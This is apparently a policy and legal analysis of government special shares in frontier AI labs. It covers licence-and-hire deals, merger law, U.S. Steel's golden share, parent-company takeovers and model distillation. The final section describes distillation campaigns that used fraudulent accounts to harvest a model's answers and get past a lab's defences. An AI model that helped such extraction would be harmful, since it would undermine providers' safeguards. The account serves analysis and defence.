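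In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type whose design was already in print. No laboratory succeeded from written sources alone, and all those that got a laser to work had been in contact with people who had already built one. Even successful builders had not known that some details, such as the length of certain wires, were important.

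MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American nuclear weapons designers for a 1995 article. The designers had elaborate computer programs, but decided when to trust the results using judgement they had learned from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, a state that later wanted the bomb would have to reinvent part of it.

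An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory in the 1960s suggests the opposite. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified material. They produced a credible design in about three years. But they never had to build it, which was the step where Collins's laboratories got stuck.

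The evidence about frontier AI is less direct. In its merger decision *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the CMA found that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless a team with the right expertise keeps developing it. A group of OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021, and within about three years its models rivalled OpenAI's. What they knew clearly helped, but they also needed billions of dollars, and many of the people who built Anthropic's models had never worked at OpenAI.

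Both examples date from before AI wrote most of the leading labs' code. Using AI this way probably puts some tacit knowledge in writing, because an AI agent's instructions and experiment logs are files that somebody can copy. It may also make a few people more valuable, since a researcher with good judgement about which experiments to run can now run far more of them. It is unclear which effect is larger, so a drafter should protect both the files and the team.

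### Paying for a team without buying the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a buyer licenses a company's technology and hires its key staff but leaves the company itself unbought. Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which made a chatbot called Pi, is the best documented. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's 70 employees, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft’s Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024). It also signed four agreements:

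- a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property;
- a waiver, in which Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims over the hiring in return for payment;
- a larger line of credit for Inflection;
- a promise to lend some of the departing staff back to Inflection for a transition period.

Google and Nvidia later made similar deals. The figures for Google's two deals come from press reports at the time.

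| Deal | Price | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Two of the three founders and most of the 70 staff | Pi, the intellectual property and a new chief executive |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot business and most of the staff |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 staff in all | The coding product and about 250 staff, whom another start-up, Cognition, took over within days |
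| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | $17 billion | The founder, the president and other key staff | The company, its products and its customer contracts |

Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, continued as an independent company with a new chief executive after licensing its technology to Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Reaches Technology Licensing Deal With Startup Groq* (2025). In its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia valued the licensed technology at $2.5 billion and recorded $14.4 billion, about 85 percent of the total, as goodwill "primarily attributable to the workforce and future development of the licensed technology". Goodwill is what a buyer pays for a business beyond the value of its identifiable assets, and companies record it only when they acquire a business. So Nvidia accounted for the deal as the acquisition of a business, though it bought no shares.

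US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) argue in a letter to Nvidia that its hiring of Groq's key employees made Groq's technology less useful to everyone else. Other companies can still license the chip designs, but from a company that has lost the people who improved them. A non-exclusive licence can therefore become nearly exclusive in practice when the licensee also hires the team.

In its deal with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, Meta spent $15 billion and hired the chief executive (The Star, *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026), but it also took a 49 percent non-voting stake. An ownership cap that counted non-voting shares would have covered this deal but none of the four in the table.

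### How the CMA found an "enterprise" in Inflection's staff

British merger law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. An enterprise is "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", so it need not be a company. In an earlier case about cross-Channel ferries, the UK Supreme Court distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", such as equipment and workers that a buyer could have found separately on the open market. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had acquired an enterprise or bare assets.

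Microsoft argued that it had merely hired people, since each employee had chosen to resign and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. It said it needed the licence only so that its new staff could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. It also argued that Inflection still controlled its own future, because it still owned Pi and could license its technology to anyone.

The CMA looked at the substance of the arrangements instead. Microsoft had gained a team with established projects and shared ways of working, which could start on Microsoft's products at once. Hiring the same number of engineers one at a time would not have given it such a team. Microsoft had also made the waiver a condition of the job offers, which weakened the argument about individual choices. Inflection needed some of its former employees back on loan to help their replacements. The CMA concluded that the team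 and its know-how would have been an enterprise even without the licence.

It then cleared the deal because Pi had few users and put little pressure on its rivals. A government with a special share would instead have asked whether Microsoft should have the team and the technology at all.

A drafter could copy the word "enterprise" into a lab's articles, but that trigger would be as slow and uncertain as material influence. The CMA treats no single factor as decisive, and it reached its conclusion more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring.

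### Later views in Europe and the United States

The European Commission also regarded the Inflection deal as a merger, but it could not act. Seven member states had asked it to review the deal, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in the Illumina/Grail merger case that a state cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself (Clifford Chance, *Taking over employees can be subject to merger control*, 2024). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2024), called the deal "a de facto takeover" but declined to review it because Inflection had no substantial operations in Germany (Cleary Gottlieb, *FCO Finds That Microsoft's Hiring of Key Inflection Employees*).

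Several EU member states have adopted powers to call in smaller deals for review, according to Crowell & Moring's *One Year After Illumina/Grail*. PYMNTS reports that the Commission is encouraging national authorities to use such powers on deals to acquire staff.

US law requires companies to report mergers above $133.9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The parties to licence-and-hire deals often take the view that this duty does not apply to them. In March the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid it, as Koenig reports in *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (2026). In June the FTC's chairman told MLex (2026) that the agency had become better at finding these deals before they closed.

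The Justice Department has been investigating whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, thinks this may be hard to prove, because antitrust law generally looks for a change of control and a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control. The department is also unlikely to make Nvidia unwind the deal, and no regulator had unwound a deal of this kind by January 2026.

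### Meta's purchase of Manus

China did reverse Meta's purchase of Manus, although that deal was an ordinary acquisition. Manus is an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users. Butterfly Effect, the start-up that made it, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In 2025, after raising $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and reincorporated in Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Meta bought the company that December for more than $2 billion.

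In the spring of 2026 China's economic planning agency ordered Meta, on national-security grounds, to unwind its purchase of Manus. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems, and Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, as Stan reports in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since the sale, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The founders were running Manus independently by September, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its future ownership as unresolved.

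A special share would have been a poor substitute for the planning agency's order. If China had held one in a Beijing subsidiary, as it does at ByteDance, the share would still have covered only that subsidiary after the business moved to Singapore. Closing an office and laying off its staff is neither a change of control nor, in the usual sense, a disposal. A lab's articles could require the government's consent before the lab moves its research team abroad, but the government would have to ask for that right in advance.

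The order also could not erase whatever Meta's engineers had learned in months of working alongside the Manus team, even if Meta gave up the company and locked it out of Meta's systems.

### What the articles can reach

No clause in the company's articles can stop researchers from leaving. Courts in England and the United States do not order people to keep working for an employer. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also makes non-compete terms void for nearly all employees, so researchers there can join a competitor immediately. English courts enforce such terms if they are reasonable, and Google DeepMind has reportedly used ones that last up to a year.

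The special shareholder can still control what the lab does to help the departing staff. The most obvious example is licensing its code and weights to their new employer. Without a license, the team has to rebuild both, and it risks a lawsuit if the results look too similar to the originals.

The lab can also waive its rights. A Californian lab has no non-compete terms to waive, but it can give up its right to sue over stolen trade secrets or broken confidentiality agreements. Microsoft evidently valued such a waiver, since it paid for one from Inflection, a Californian company. According to press reports, the waiver accounted for about $30 million of the $650 million.

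A lab can make it easy for a buyer to hire a whole team at once, for example by giving the buyer a list of the lab's best researchers, inviting the buyer to address them, or shortening their notice periods. If the lab refuses to help, the buyer has to find and persuade people one by one, and the lab can make counter-offers.

Payments to investors affect whether a lab resists losing its staff. Shareholders who are about to lose the team and get nothing will want the board to fight the deal. If the buyer pays a large licence fee and the lab passes it on to shareholders, they do about as well as in a sale. Inflection's investors reportedly got their money back with a modest profit. A veto over such payments would give shareholders less reason to agree to the deal.

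### A trigger based on departing staff

The articles could combine these points in a clause like this:

> If at least 20 percent of the company's key staff move to one buyer within 12 months, or the company has reason to expect that they will, the company may not, without the special shareholder's consent, license its frontier technology to the buyer, agree with the buyer to release claims over the hiring, help the buyer recruit, or pay its shareholders from money the buyer provides.

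"Key staff" would mean the people on a list of those who design, run or secure the training of frontier models. The lab would update the list every three months and send it to the special shareholder. "Buyer" would include the buyer's affiliates and any company it acquires, so the definition would still cover a team that left to found a start-up which the buyer acquired six months later.

Suppose the lab with $60 billion of net assets has 3,000 employees, of whom 200 are key staff. A cloud company hires 12 of the key staff in February, 15 in May and 18 in September, for a total of 45, or 22.5 percent. None of them needed anyone's consent to leave. In October the lab proposes to license its training code to the cloud company for $6 billion, drop any claims over the hiring and pay most of the money to its shareholders. The lab needs consent for this under the new clause, but would not under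 the Rolls-Royce rule because the licence, even if it counted as a disposal, would be well below the $15 billion threshold.

The lab might add 60 junior engineers to the list in the summer to lower the percentage to 17.3. The clause should therefore use the list as it stood at the start of the 12 months.

Google's deals show why the clause should not measure departures as a share of all employees. About 23 percent of Character.AI's staff moved to Google, but only around 14 percent of Windsurf's did, because Windsurf had a large sales force that Google did not want. A 20 percent test would have missed the Windsurf deal, even though Google hired the chief executive and much of the research team. A percentage test can also miss the loss of a few important people. If ten people lead a lab's training work, losing six of them to one buyer might matter more than losing 40 others, so the drafter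 could add a separate threshold for named leaders.

A harder problem is that a lab can sign the licence before any staff leave. At Inflection, the waiver came before the job offers. The words "reason to expect" would cover a lab that had planned the hiring with the buyer, as Inflection had, but a lab could still claim that the departures surprised it. To deal with this, every licence of frontier technology could be made to end automatically if the licensee hired 20 percent of the key staff in the following year without the special shareholder's approval. The licensee might keep a copy of the code but would lose the right to use it.

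### Does the clause restrain workers?

Microsoft told the CMA that hiring from other companies is an important part of a free labour market, and researchers could fairly object to this clause on the same ground. The clause does not prohibit anyone from leaving, but a cloud company that wanted a licence would have a reason to stop at 39 hires, and the fortieth researcher would lose a job offer because of a rule they had never agreed to.

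A higher threshold would reduce that drawback only by making the clause easier to avoid. It would help more to require the special shareholder to answer within, say, 30 days, so that the buyer could apply for consent instead of turning people away. The lab and the buyer should also not agree to stop at 39 hires. Agreements between employers to limit hiring are often illegal in the United States, and prosecutors have treated some as crimes.

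If a minister could stop a lab from releasing an employee from a non-compete term, the government would in effect be enforcing that term against someone who only wanted to change jobs. The lab should therefore be free to release any individual on request, and the clause should apply only to releases that the lab negotiates with the new employer. The clause should also exempt payments to employees for their own shares, since they would otherwise have to wait for a minister's decision before being paid for work they had already done.

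With those exceptions, California's ban on non-compete terms would probably not defeat the clause. In *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020), the state's supreme court held that a restraint between businesses is valid if it is reasonable, but a term that stops an employee from working for a competitor is generally void. The clause restricts the lab's dealings, not the researchers'. A court might rule differently if the lab used the clause to frighten people out of leaving.

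Licence-and-hire deals can also be bad for workers. When Google hired Windsurf's leaders, many of the employees who stayed reportedly expected little or nothing from the deal until Cognition agreed to buy the company. A minister could approve such a deal on condition that the remaining staff get a share of the money.

A buyer can hire all 200 of the lab's key staff without buying anything from the lab, which would leave the special shareholder with nothing to veto. The buyer would have to train its own models, and the lab could sue over any files the staff took with them.

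## What if control changes at the lab's parent company?

A buyer can acquire a lab's weights, contracts and staff together by buying the company that owns the lab. This is called an upstream change of control. The parent still holds the lab's shares, so a veto over transfers of those shares may not apply. The parent's shareholders can usually sell freely, because the lab's articles bind only the lab and its shareholders.

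### A British special share in Google DeepMind

Suppose the British government held a special share in Google DeepMind's English company, and the articles required the minister's consent to any transfer of DeepMind's shares. Alphabet, which owns the whole company, would need consent to sell it to a rival. If the rival bought Alphabet instead, DeepMind's share register would not change, so the minister's consent would not be required. Alphabet could also avoid the requirement by selling the subsidiary through which it held DeepMind.

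Alphabet's *Certificate of Incorporation* establishes the company under Delaware law, and the articles of its English subsidiary, DeepMind, would not restrict dealings in Alphabet's stock. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of its votes, mostly through shares with ten votes each. Those shares generally turn into one-vote shares when a founder sells them. If one founder sold out, nobody would have a majority. The usual definition of a change of control would not apply, because the two founders would have lost control of Alphabet without anyone gaining it. The government might not mind, but a later takeover would be easier, since a bidder today needs the founders' agreement.

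### The Coroin litigation

English courts considered an upstream sale in a dispute over three London hotels, Claridge's, the Connaught and the Berkeley. According to Law Gazette's *Member*, a report of the appeal, five investors or groups of investors formed a company called Coroin in 2004 to buy these hotels and a fourth, which it later sold. The shareholders had agreed that nobody could transfer a share "nor any interest therein" without following a set procedure, which generally meant offering it to the other shareholders first.

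The Barclay brothers wanted the hotels but could not reach a deal with Patrick McKillen, who owned 36 percent of Coroin. They bought Misland, a Cypriot company that held another 24.78 percent, from its parent. Misland remained the registered owner of those shares. McKillen argued that Misland's parent had an "interest" in the shares and had transferred it by selling Misland, so the other shareholders should have had the first chance to buy them.

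The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in February 2012, upholding a decision by Mr Justice David Richards. According to a summary of that decision by TELFA, a network of law firms, Misland had the same legal and beneficial ownership of its Coroin shares after the sale as before. English law treats the freedom to sell a share as an important part of owning it, so a restriction has to be clear. The appeal judges added that a court's task is not to improve a document.

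McKillen also relied on a clause about transfers within a group. A corporate shareholder could move its Coroin shares to a sister company, but the sister company had to transfer them back before leaving the group. If Misland's parent had put the shares in a new subsidiary and tried to sell that subsidiary, the clause would have applied. It did not apply to the sale of Misland itself, and the judges would not extend it.

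TELFA calls the outcome rather unsatisfactory, because the investors had meant to choose their partners. Richards also pointed out that a court cannot correct ("rectify") a company's articles to match what the parties really agreed.

The same word would probably have worked in the articles of BAE Systems or Rolls-Royce, whose wider definition of "interest" would have given whoever bought Misland an interest in the shares it held. If DeepMind had a 15 percent limit of this kind, its articles would need an exemption for Alphabet. If the exemption covered only Alphabet itself, a buyer of Alphabet would be over the limit, but if it covered "shares held by Alphabet", the buyer would be protected too.

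McKillen's other main complaint was about the Barclays' agreements with another shareholder, Derek Quinlan (Richards, 2012, *Patrick McKillen v. Misland (Cyprus) Investments Ltd & 10 others*). The law firm White & Case concludes from the case that a restriction on disposals should also cover transfers of voting rights, including votes on the board, and agreements to do anything the restriction prohibits. Without such wording, a buyer that does not yet own the parent or the lab might control how the parent votes its shares in the lab.

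### The share in U.S. Steel

The American government's special share is also in a subsidiary, U.S. Steel. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy the company for nearly $15 billion. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, but President Trump allowed it that June on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Under that agreement, Nippon Steel promised to invest $11 billion and the government received a share with no economic value, according to *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), an article in the Harvard Law Review. The government can also appoint one director.

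Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces Article VI of the certificate of incorporation that U.S. Steel filed in June 2025. The company needs written consent for ten kinds of decision:

| Decision | Limits |
|---|---|
| Amend or waive any part of the certificate | Does not apply to changes that the security agreement provides for |
| Change the company's name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal domicile abroad | None |
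| Reduce or delay the promised investment | Subject to permits |
| Close, idle or sell a plant | Until June 2027 for Granite City and June 2035 for the others, with exceptions for temporary idling and events beyond the company's control |
| Depart from the government's recommendations on trade cases | None |
| Buy a competing American business | Material purchases only |
| Sell steel at less than 85 percent of a market index | Averaged over six months |
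| Accept direct financial help from the Japanese government | Does not apply to commercial loans from state lenders or to research in Japan |
| Cut employees' base salaries | Until June 2030 |
| Change where it gets steel and raw materials | Material changes that do not benefit the company or its customers |

An act without consent is void, and the company cannot do any of these things "indirectly by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". That wording closely resembles the clause that protected Avatex's preferred stockholders, and it should stop U.S. Steel from removing the veto by merging into a shell company.

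While Donald Trump is president, the consent must come from Trump or a designee. At any other time it comes from the Treasury and Commerce departments. The White House told the Associated Press that the share belongs to whoever is president (*US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have*, 2025), but the certificate names only Trump. A drafter would do better to name an office, as British special shares do, because the powers then pass to each new holder without special wording.

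In September 2025 U.S. Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant in Illinois that operations would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company's chief executive by phone that Trump would use the share, according to Fortune (2025). Within days the company dropped the plan. The White House, quoted by Transport Topics (2025), said it acted "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority", though *Tools of Statecraft* describes this as a veto. So nobody had to decide whether the plan was a "temporary idling", which the certificate allows.

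Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, delegated the consent powers on 20 November to William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the government's director. Both serve while they are government employees, unless Trump decides otherwise. The letter calls the share the Class G Preferred Stock and cites the company's Sixth Amended and Restated Certificate. According to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*, the June text was the Fifth. The powers now appear in Article IV, and their details may also have changed.

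The share has gaps even on jobs, its main subject. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) reports that the share does not stop U.S. Steel from moving work to non-union plants, one of the union's chief fears about the takeover.

### If someone bought Nippon Steel

None of the ten items in the June certificate covers a change in who owns Nippon Steel, or even a sale of U.S. Steel's own shares. Nippon Steel could apparently sell all of U.S. Steel without consent, even though U.S. Steel would need consent to sell the Granite City plant before June 2027.

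The US Steel certificate covers a merger only if the merger brings about one of the listed results, such as the loss of the certificate itself. The Deep Dive therefore overstates the power when it describes Trump as able to block mergers. In *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, published two days before the deal closed, Bauerle Danzman (2025) wrote that the share would let Washington "fully control any future sale of the company", but the certificate does not support that claim.

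If a steelmaker from a third country bought all of Nippon Steel in 2028 and left U.S. Steel's name, plants, prices and wages alone, nothing on the list would have happened. One item would also stop working properly, because it prohibits subsidies from the Japanese government but not from the new owner's government.

The government would still have other powers. The national security agreement, which is not fully public, may include a promise about Nippon Steel's ownership. CFIUS could probably also review the purchase, unless the buyer was American.

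The White House order that allowed the original takeover, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel*, extends to deals made through the buyers' "immediate, intermediate, or ultimate" foreign owners. This wording covers attempts by Nippon Steel's side to buy U.S. Steel indirectly, but it doesn't cover somebody else buying Nippon Steel. The order also reserves the president's authority to issue further orders about either company. Cooley, Carone and Liu (2025) point out in *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* that Trump had reopened the case by relying on the same reservation in Biden's order. A later president might use this authority against a new owner of Nippon Steel, but it comes from the statute, not the share.

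### What the Dutch state did about Nexperia

In 2017 the Dutch company NXP sold Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, to Chinese investors. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, then took control largely by buying interests in the holding entities above Nexperia. The Netherlands had no special share in Nexperia, but even a veto over transfers of Nexperia's own shares might well not have covered that purchase. The Dutch investment screening law came into force in 2023 and applies retroactively only to investments made since September 2020.

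On 30 September 2025 the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 emergency law, the Goods Availability Act, to gain power to block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. The ministry feared that the company would move technology and production out of Europe. The next day an Amsterdam court, at the request of other Nexperia executives, suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech. The court soon put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under an independent administrator.

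China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged about 70 percent of the company's chips, and some carmakers had to cut production. Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. The court's measures stayed in force, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management. Nexperia's Chinese subsidiary had by then stopped taking instructions from the headquarters in Nijmegen.

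Control of Nexperia's parent did not change in 2025, so Karremans could not have used a special share that only let him veto changes of control. A veto over moving technology abroad would have been more useful. The emergency law had the advantage of covering any harmful decision, whether or not a drafter had anticipated it. But the Dutch state could not enforce its orders at factories in China, and a British minister would have similar trouble controlling copies of DeepMind's weights in Alphabet's overseas data centres.

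### Following ownership to the top

A look-through clause applies to whoever ultimately controls a shareholder, however many companies stand in between. Britain has used one in its special share in a subsidiary. Another Fortune (2025) article lists two dockyards owned by the engineering company Babcock among the businesses in which the government holds special shares. Babcock has stated in its annual reports that the share in its Devonport dockyard lets the Ministry of Defence remove the dockyard's directors, or require Babcock to sell its shares in the dockyard, if the ministry considers that someone has gained unacceptable ownership, influence or control. One example is a foreigner who directly or indirectly acquires more than 30 percent of Babcock itself.

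The Devonport clause avoids the problem in Coroin because its trigger refers to the parent by name. It also leaves a lot to the ministry's judgement, since a stake above 30 percent is not automatically unacceptable and a smaller one can be. A lab's investors would probably want firmer limits.

A clause that uses percentages has to specify how to measure a stake held through several companies. Suppose a foreign fund owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of the parent, which owns 60 percent of the lab. Multiplying the stakes gives the fund 21.6 percent of the lab, which is below a 25 percent limit. Yet the fund controls every company in the chain, so it can direct 60 percent of the lab's votes. Counting only stakes held through controlled companies would catch this fund but could miss other large investors. An investor with 30 percent of a parent that wholly owns the lab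 might not control the parent and would then count as having no stake, although multiplication gives 30 percent. The articles could use whichever figure is higher.

They should also list the people who control the parent when the government receives its share, such as Page and Brin at Alphabet, and require consent when that list changes. This would cover a founder's sale that left nobody in control. A founder's death or divorce might then also require the minister's consent, so the clause would need an exemption for inheritance, at least until the minister had reviewed the heirs.

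DeepMind would have trouble finding out who ultimately owned Alphabet's stock. The articles could make the parent report changes in its own ownership, but they could not impose that duty on a trust or fund three levels above it.

### Treating a sale of the parent as a transfer

The look-through definition identifies who controls the lab but has no consequence by itself. The articles can add one by treating a change of control at any company above the lab as a transfer of that company's shares in the lab. If the transfer needed the minister's consent and the minister refused, the articles could suspend the parent's votes and require it to sell the lab to an approved buyer.

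| Event | Does a veto over transfers of the lab's shares apply? | Does the wider clause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The parent sells the lab | Yes | Yes |
| The parent sells the subsidiary that holds the lab | Probably not, after Coroin | Yes |
| A rival buys the parent | Probably not, after Coroin | Yes |
| A founder sells, and nobody controls the parent | No | Only if losing control counts |
| The lab sends its weights to the parent | No | No |

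The suspension should be automatic. Under BAE's rules, the directors decide whether a holder has broken the limit, but a wholly owned lab's parent can appoint and remove the lab's directors, so a new owner could replace them on its first day.

Under the clause, Alphabet's stockholders could sell to anyone, and the minister could only separate DeepMind from the buyer afterwards. By then the buyer might have had weeks of access to the models. A better clause would require the parent to apply for consent before the sale closed, with the option of selling the lab to someone else first.

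Alphabet might fairly object that a minister with a share in a lab could delay a deal much larger than the lab itself. If the parent were worth $2 trillion and the lab $200 billion, the deal would be worth ten times as much as the lab. A foreign parent would probably demand a short deadline for the minister's answer, or refuse to accept the share.

### A promise from the parent

A parent can also sign a contract with the government, called a parent undertaking. Nippon Steel did this when it and U.S. Steel signed the national security agreement. The parent could promise to give notice of any takeover bid it receives, and not to support one until the minister has approved the lab's new owner or the lab has moved out of the group. The promise would normally still bind the parent after a takeover.

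A board can't promise much on behalf of its stockholders, though. A bidder can offer to buy their stock directly, and Alphabet would not break its promise if Page and Brin accepted. The founders would have to sign the promise too for it to cover such a sale, and a widely held company has no controlling founders who could sign. The government might also have to enforce the promise in the parent's home country, against a buyer that had already taken over.

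*Tools of Statecraft* notes that companies must either agree to terms like U.S. Steel's or abandon their deal. A government therefore has the most bargaining power while a parent is waiting for approval to buy a lab. Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014 gave Britain that opportunity, but ministers had no general power to review such deals on national-security grounds until the Act of 2021.

### Copies the parent already has

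A parent company may have the lab's model weights long before anyone buys the parent, especially if the lab's articles copy Rolls-Royce's exemption for transfers within the group. Google runs Gemini, the main model that Google DeepMind develops, in its own data centres and products. If a rival bought Alphabet and the minister forced a sale of DeepMind, Google would still have its copies of the weights.

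Without the exemption, the lab would need the minister's consent before giving its parent the weights. That might suit a lab that sells its models independently and whose parent is only an investor. It would be very disruptive at DeepMind, whose researchers work with Google's engineers and chips every day. The minister could give a general consent covering named companies and data centres, but most of the weights would then be outside the company in which the government held its share.

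A compromise based on the Coroin clause would require each group company that received the weights to accept the lab's restrictions and to delete its copies before leaving the group. But if the whole group were sold, no company would leave it, so the clause would have to treat a change of control of the parent as if every company had left. The parent would also have to sign the clause, and the government would still have to take the new owner's word that it had deleted every copy.

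## Can a model's abilities be copied without any transaction?

A company that cannot buy a lab, license its model or hire its staff may still be able to reproduce some of the model's abilities by collecting its answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, requires nothing from the lab except ordinary access to the model. The lab makes no deal that a special shareholder could block, and it may not know who has the answers.

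### What distillation passes on

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the "teacher" and the model that learns from them the "student". They send the teacher many questions and save its replies. In the simplest method, they then measure how likely the student was to produce each reply, word by word, and adjust the student's weights to make that reply more likely. For example, the student might give the teacher's next word a 10 percent chance before training and an 80 percent chance afterwards. With enough examples, the student also starts to answer new questions more like the teacher would.

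A lab that distils its own model can train the copy on the probability the original gave to every possible next word, which carries more information than the chosen word alone. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, notes that an outsider copying a commercial model sees only the text of its responses. Labs also tend to show customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full reasoning, which is especially useful for training.

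In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a test of distillation with its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. It used about 800,000 examples to train a student model with roughly a twentieth as many weights. The student scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics exam, against 79.8 percent for R1. The same small model scored only 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, without R1's answers. On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1 percent and R1 scored 71.5 percent. Distillation therefore passed on most of the ability that these exams measure, though DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning, which an outsider would mostly lack.

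Newer methods let the student attempt each task before it learns from the teacher. In Alibaba's tests on a small model in 2025, this raised the score on the same mathematics exam from 55.0 to 74.4 percent. Alibaba owned the teacher and could see its probabilities, but researchers have since developed similar methods that need only the teacher's text. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026), which proposes one, acknowledges that such work makes capabilities easier to transfer and can pass a teacher's undesirable behaviour to the student.

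The copier does not get the lab's weights, training code or data, and the student model learns only what the copier's questions bring out. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, writes in the newsletter Interconnects that the benefits are very uneven. A lab that is weak in some area can improve quickly by copying the leader, but a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student worse. The best models also need a lot of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, so the copier still needs chips and skilled engineers.

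However, a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus for a time, and thinks this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus.

### The labs' allegations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. In February 2026 it sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new methods to get past OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

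Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It traced the accounts through network addresses and other technical data, and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

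Later figures are much larger. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic's September disclosures bring the total for five campaigns to nearly 200 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP, includes a campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba.

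| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Disclosed February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | 151 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their figures can't be added together. All the counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

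DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it used in its own R1 test, and Lambert expects they had a negligible effect. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are about sixteen times the number of examples in that test. The comparison is rough, because a lab usually discards many answers before training. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

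### The American response and the Chinese replies

The US government has sided with the labs. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on some benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. That month, Yusuf Mahmood testified to the House committee on China that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese ones of distillation.

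In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that anyone can download, and just afterwards Kratsios accused the company of targeting Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He presented no evidence that K3 was trained on Fable's answers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). A Moonshot employee replied that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and added sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

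Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch. It might be long enough to add some of Fable's answers to the last stage of training, especially for a company that could redirect its questions as fast as MiniMax reportedly did. AI researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot had enough time.

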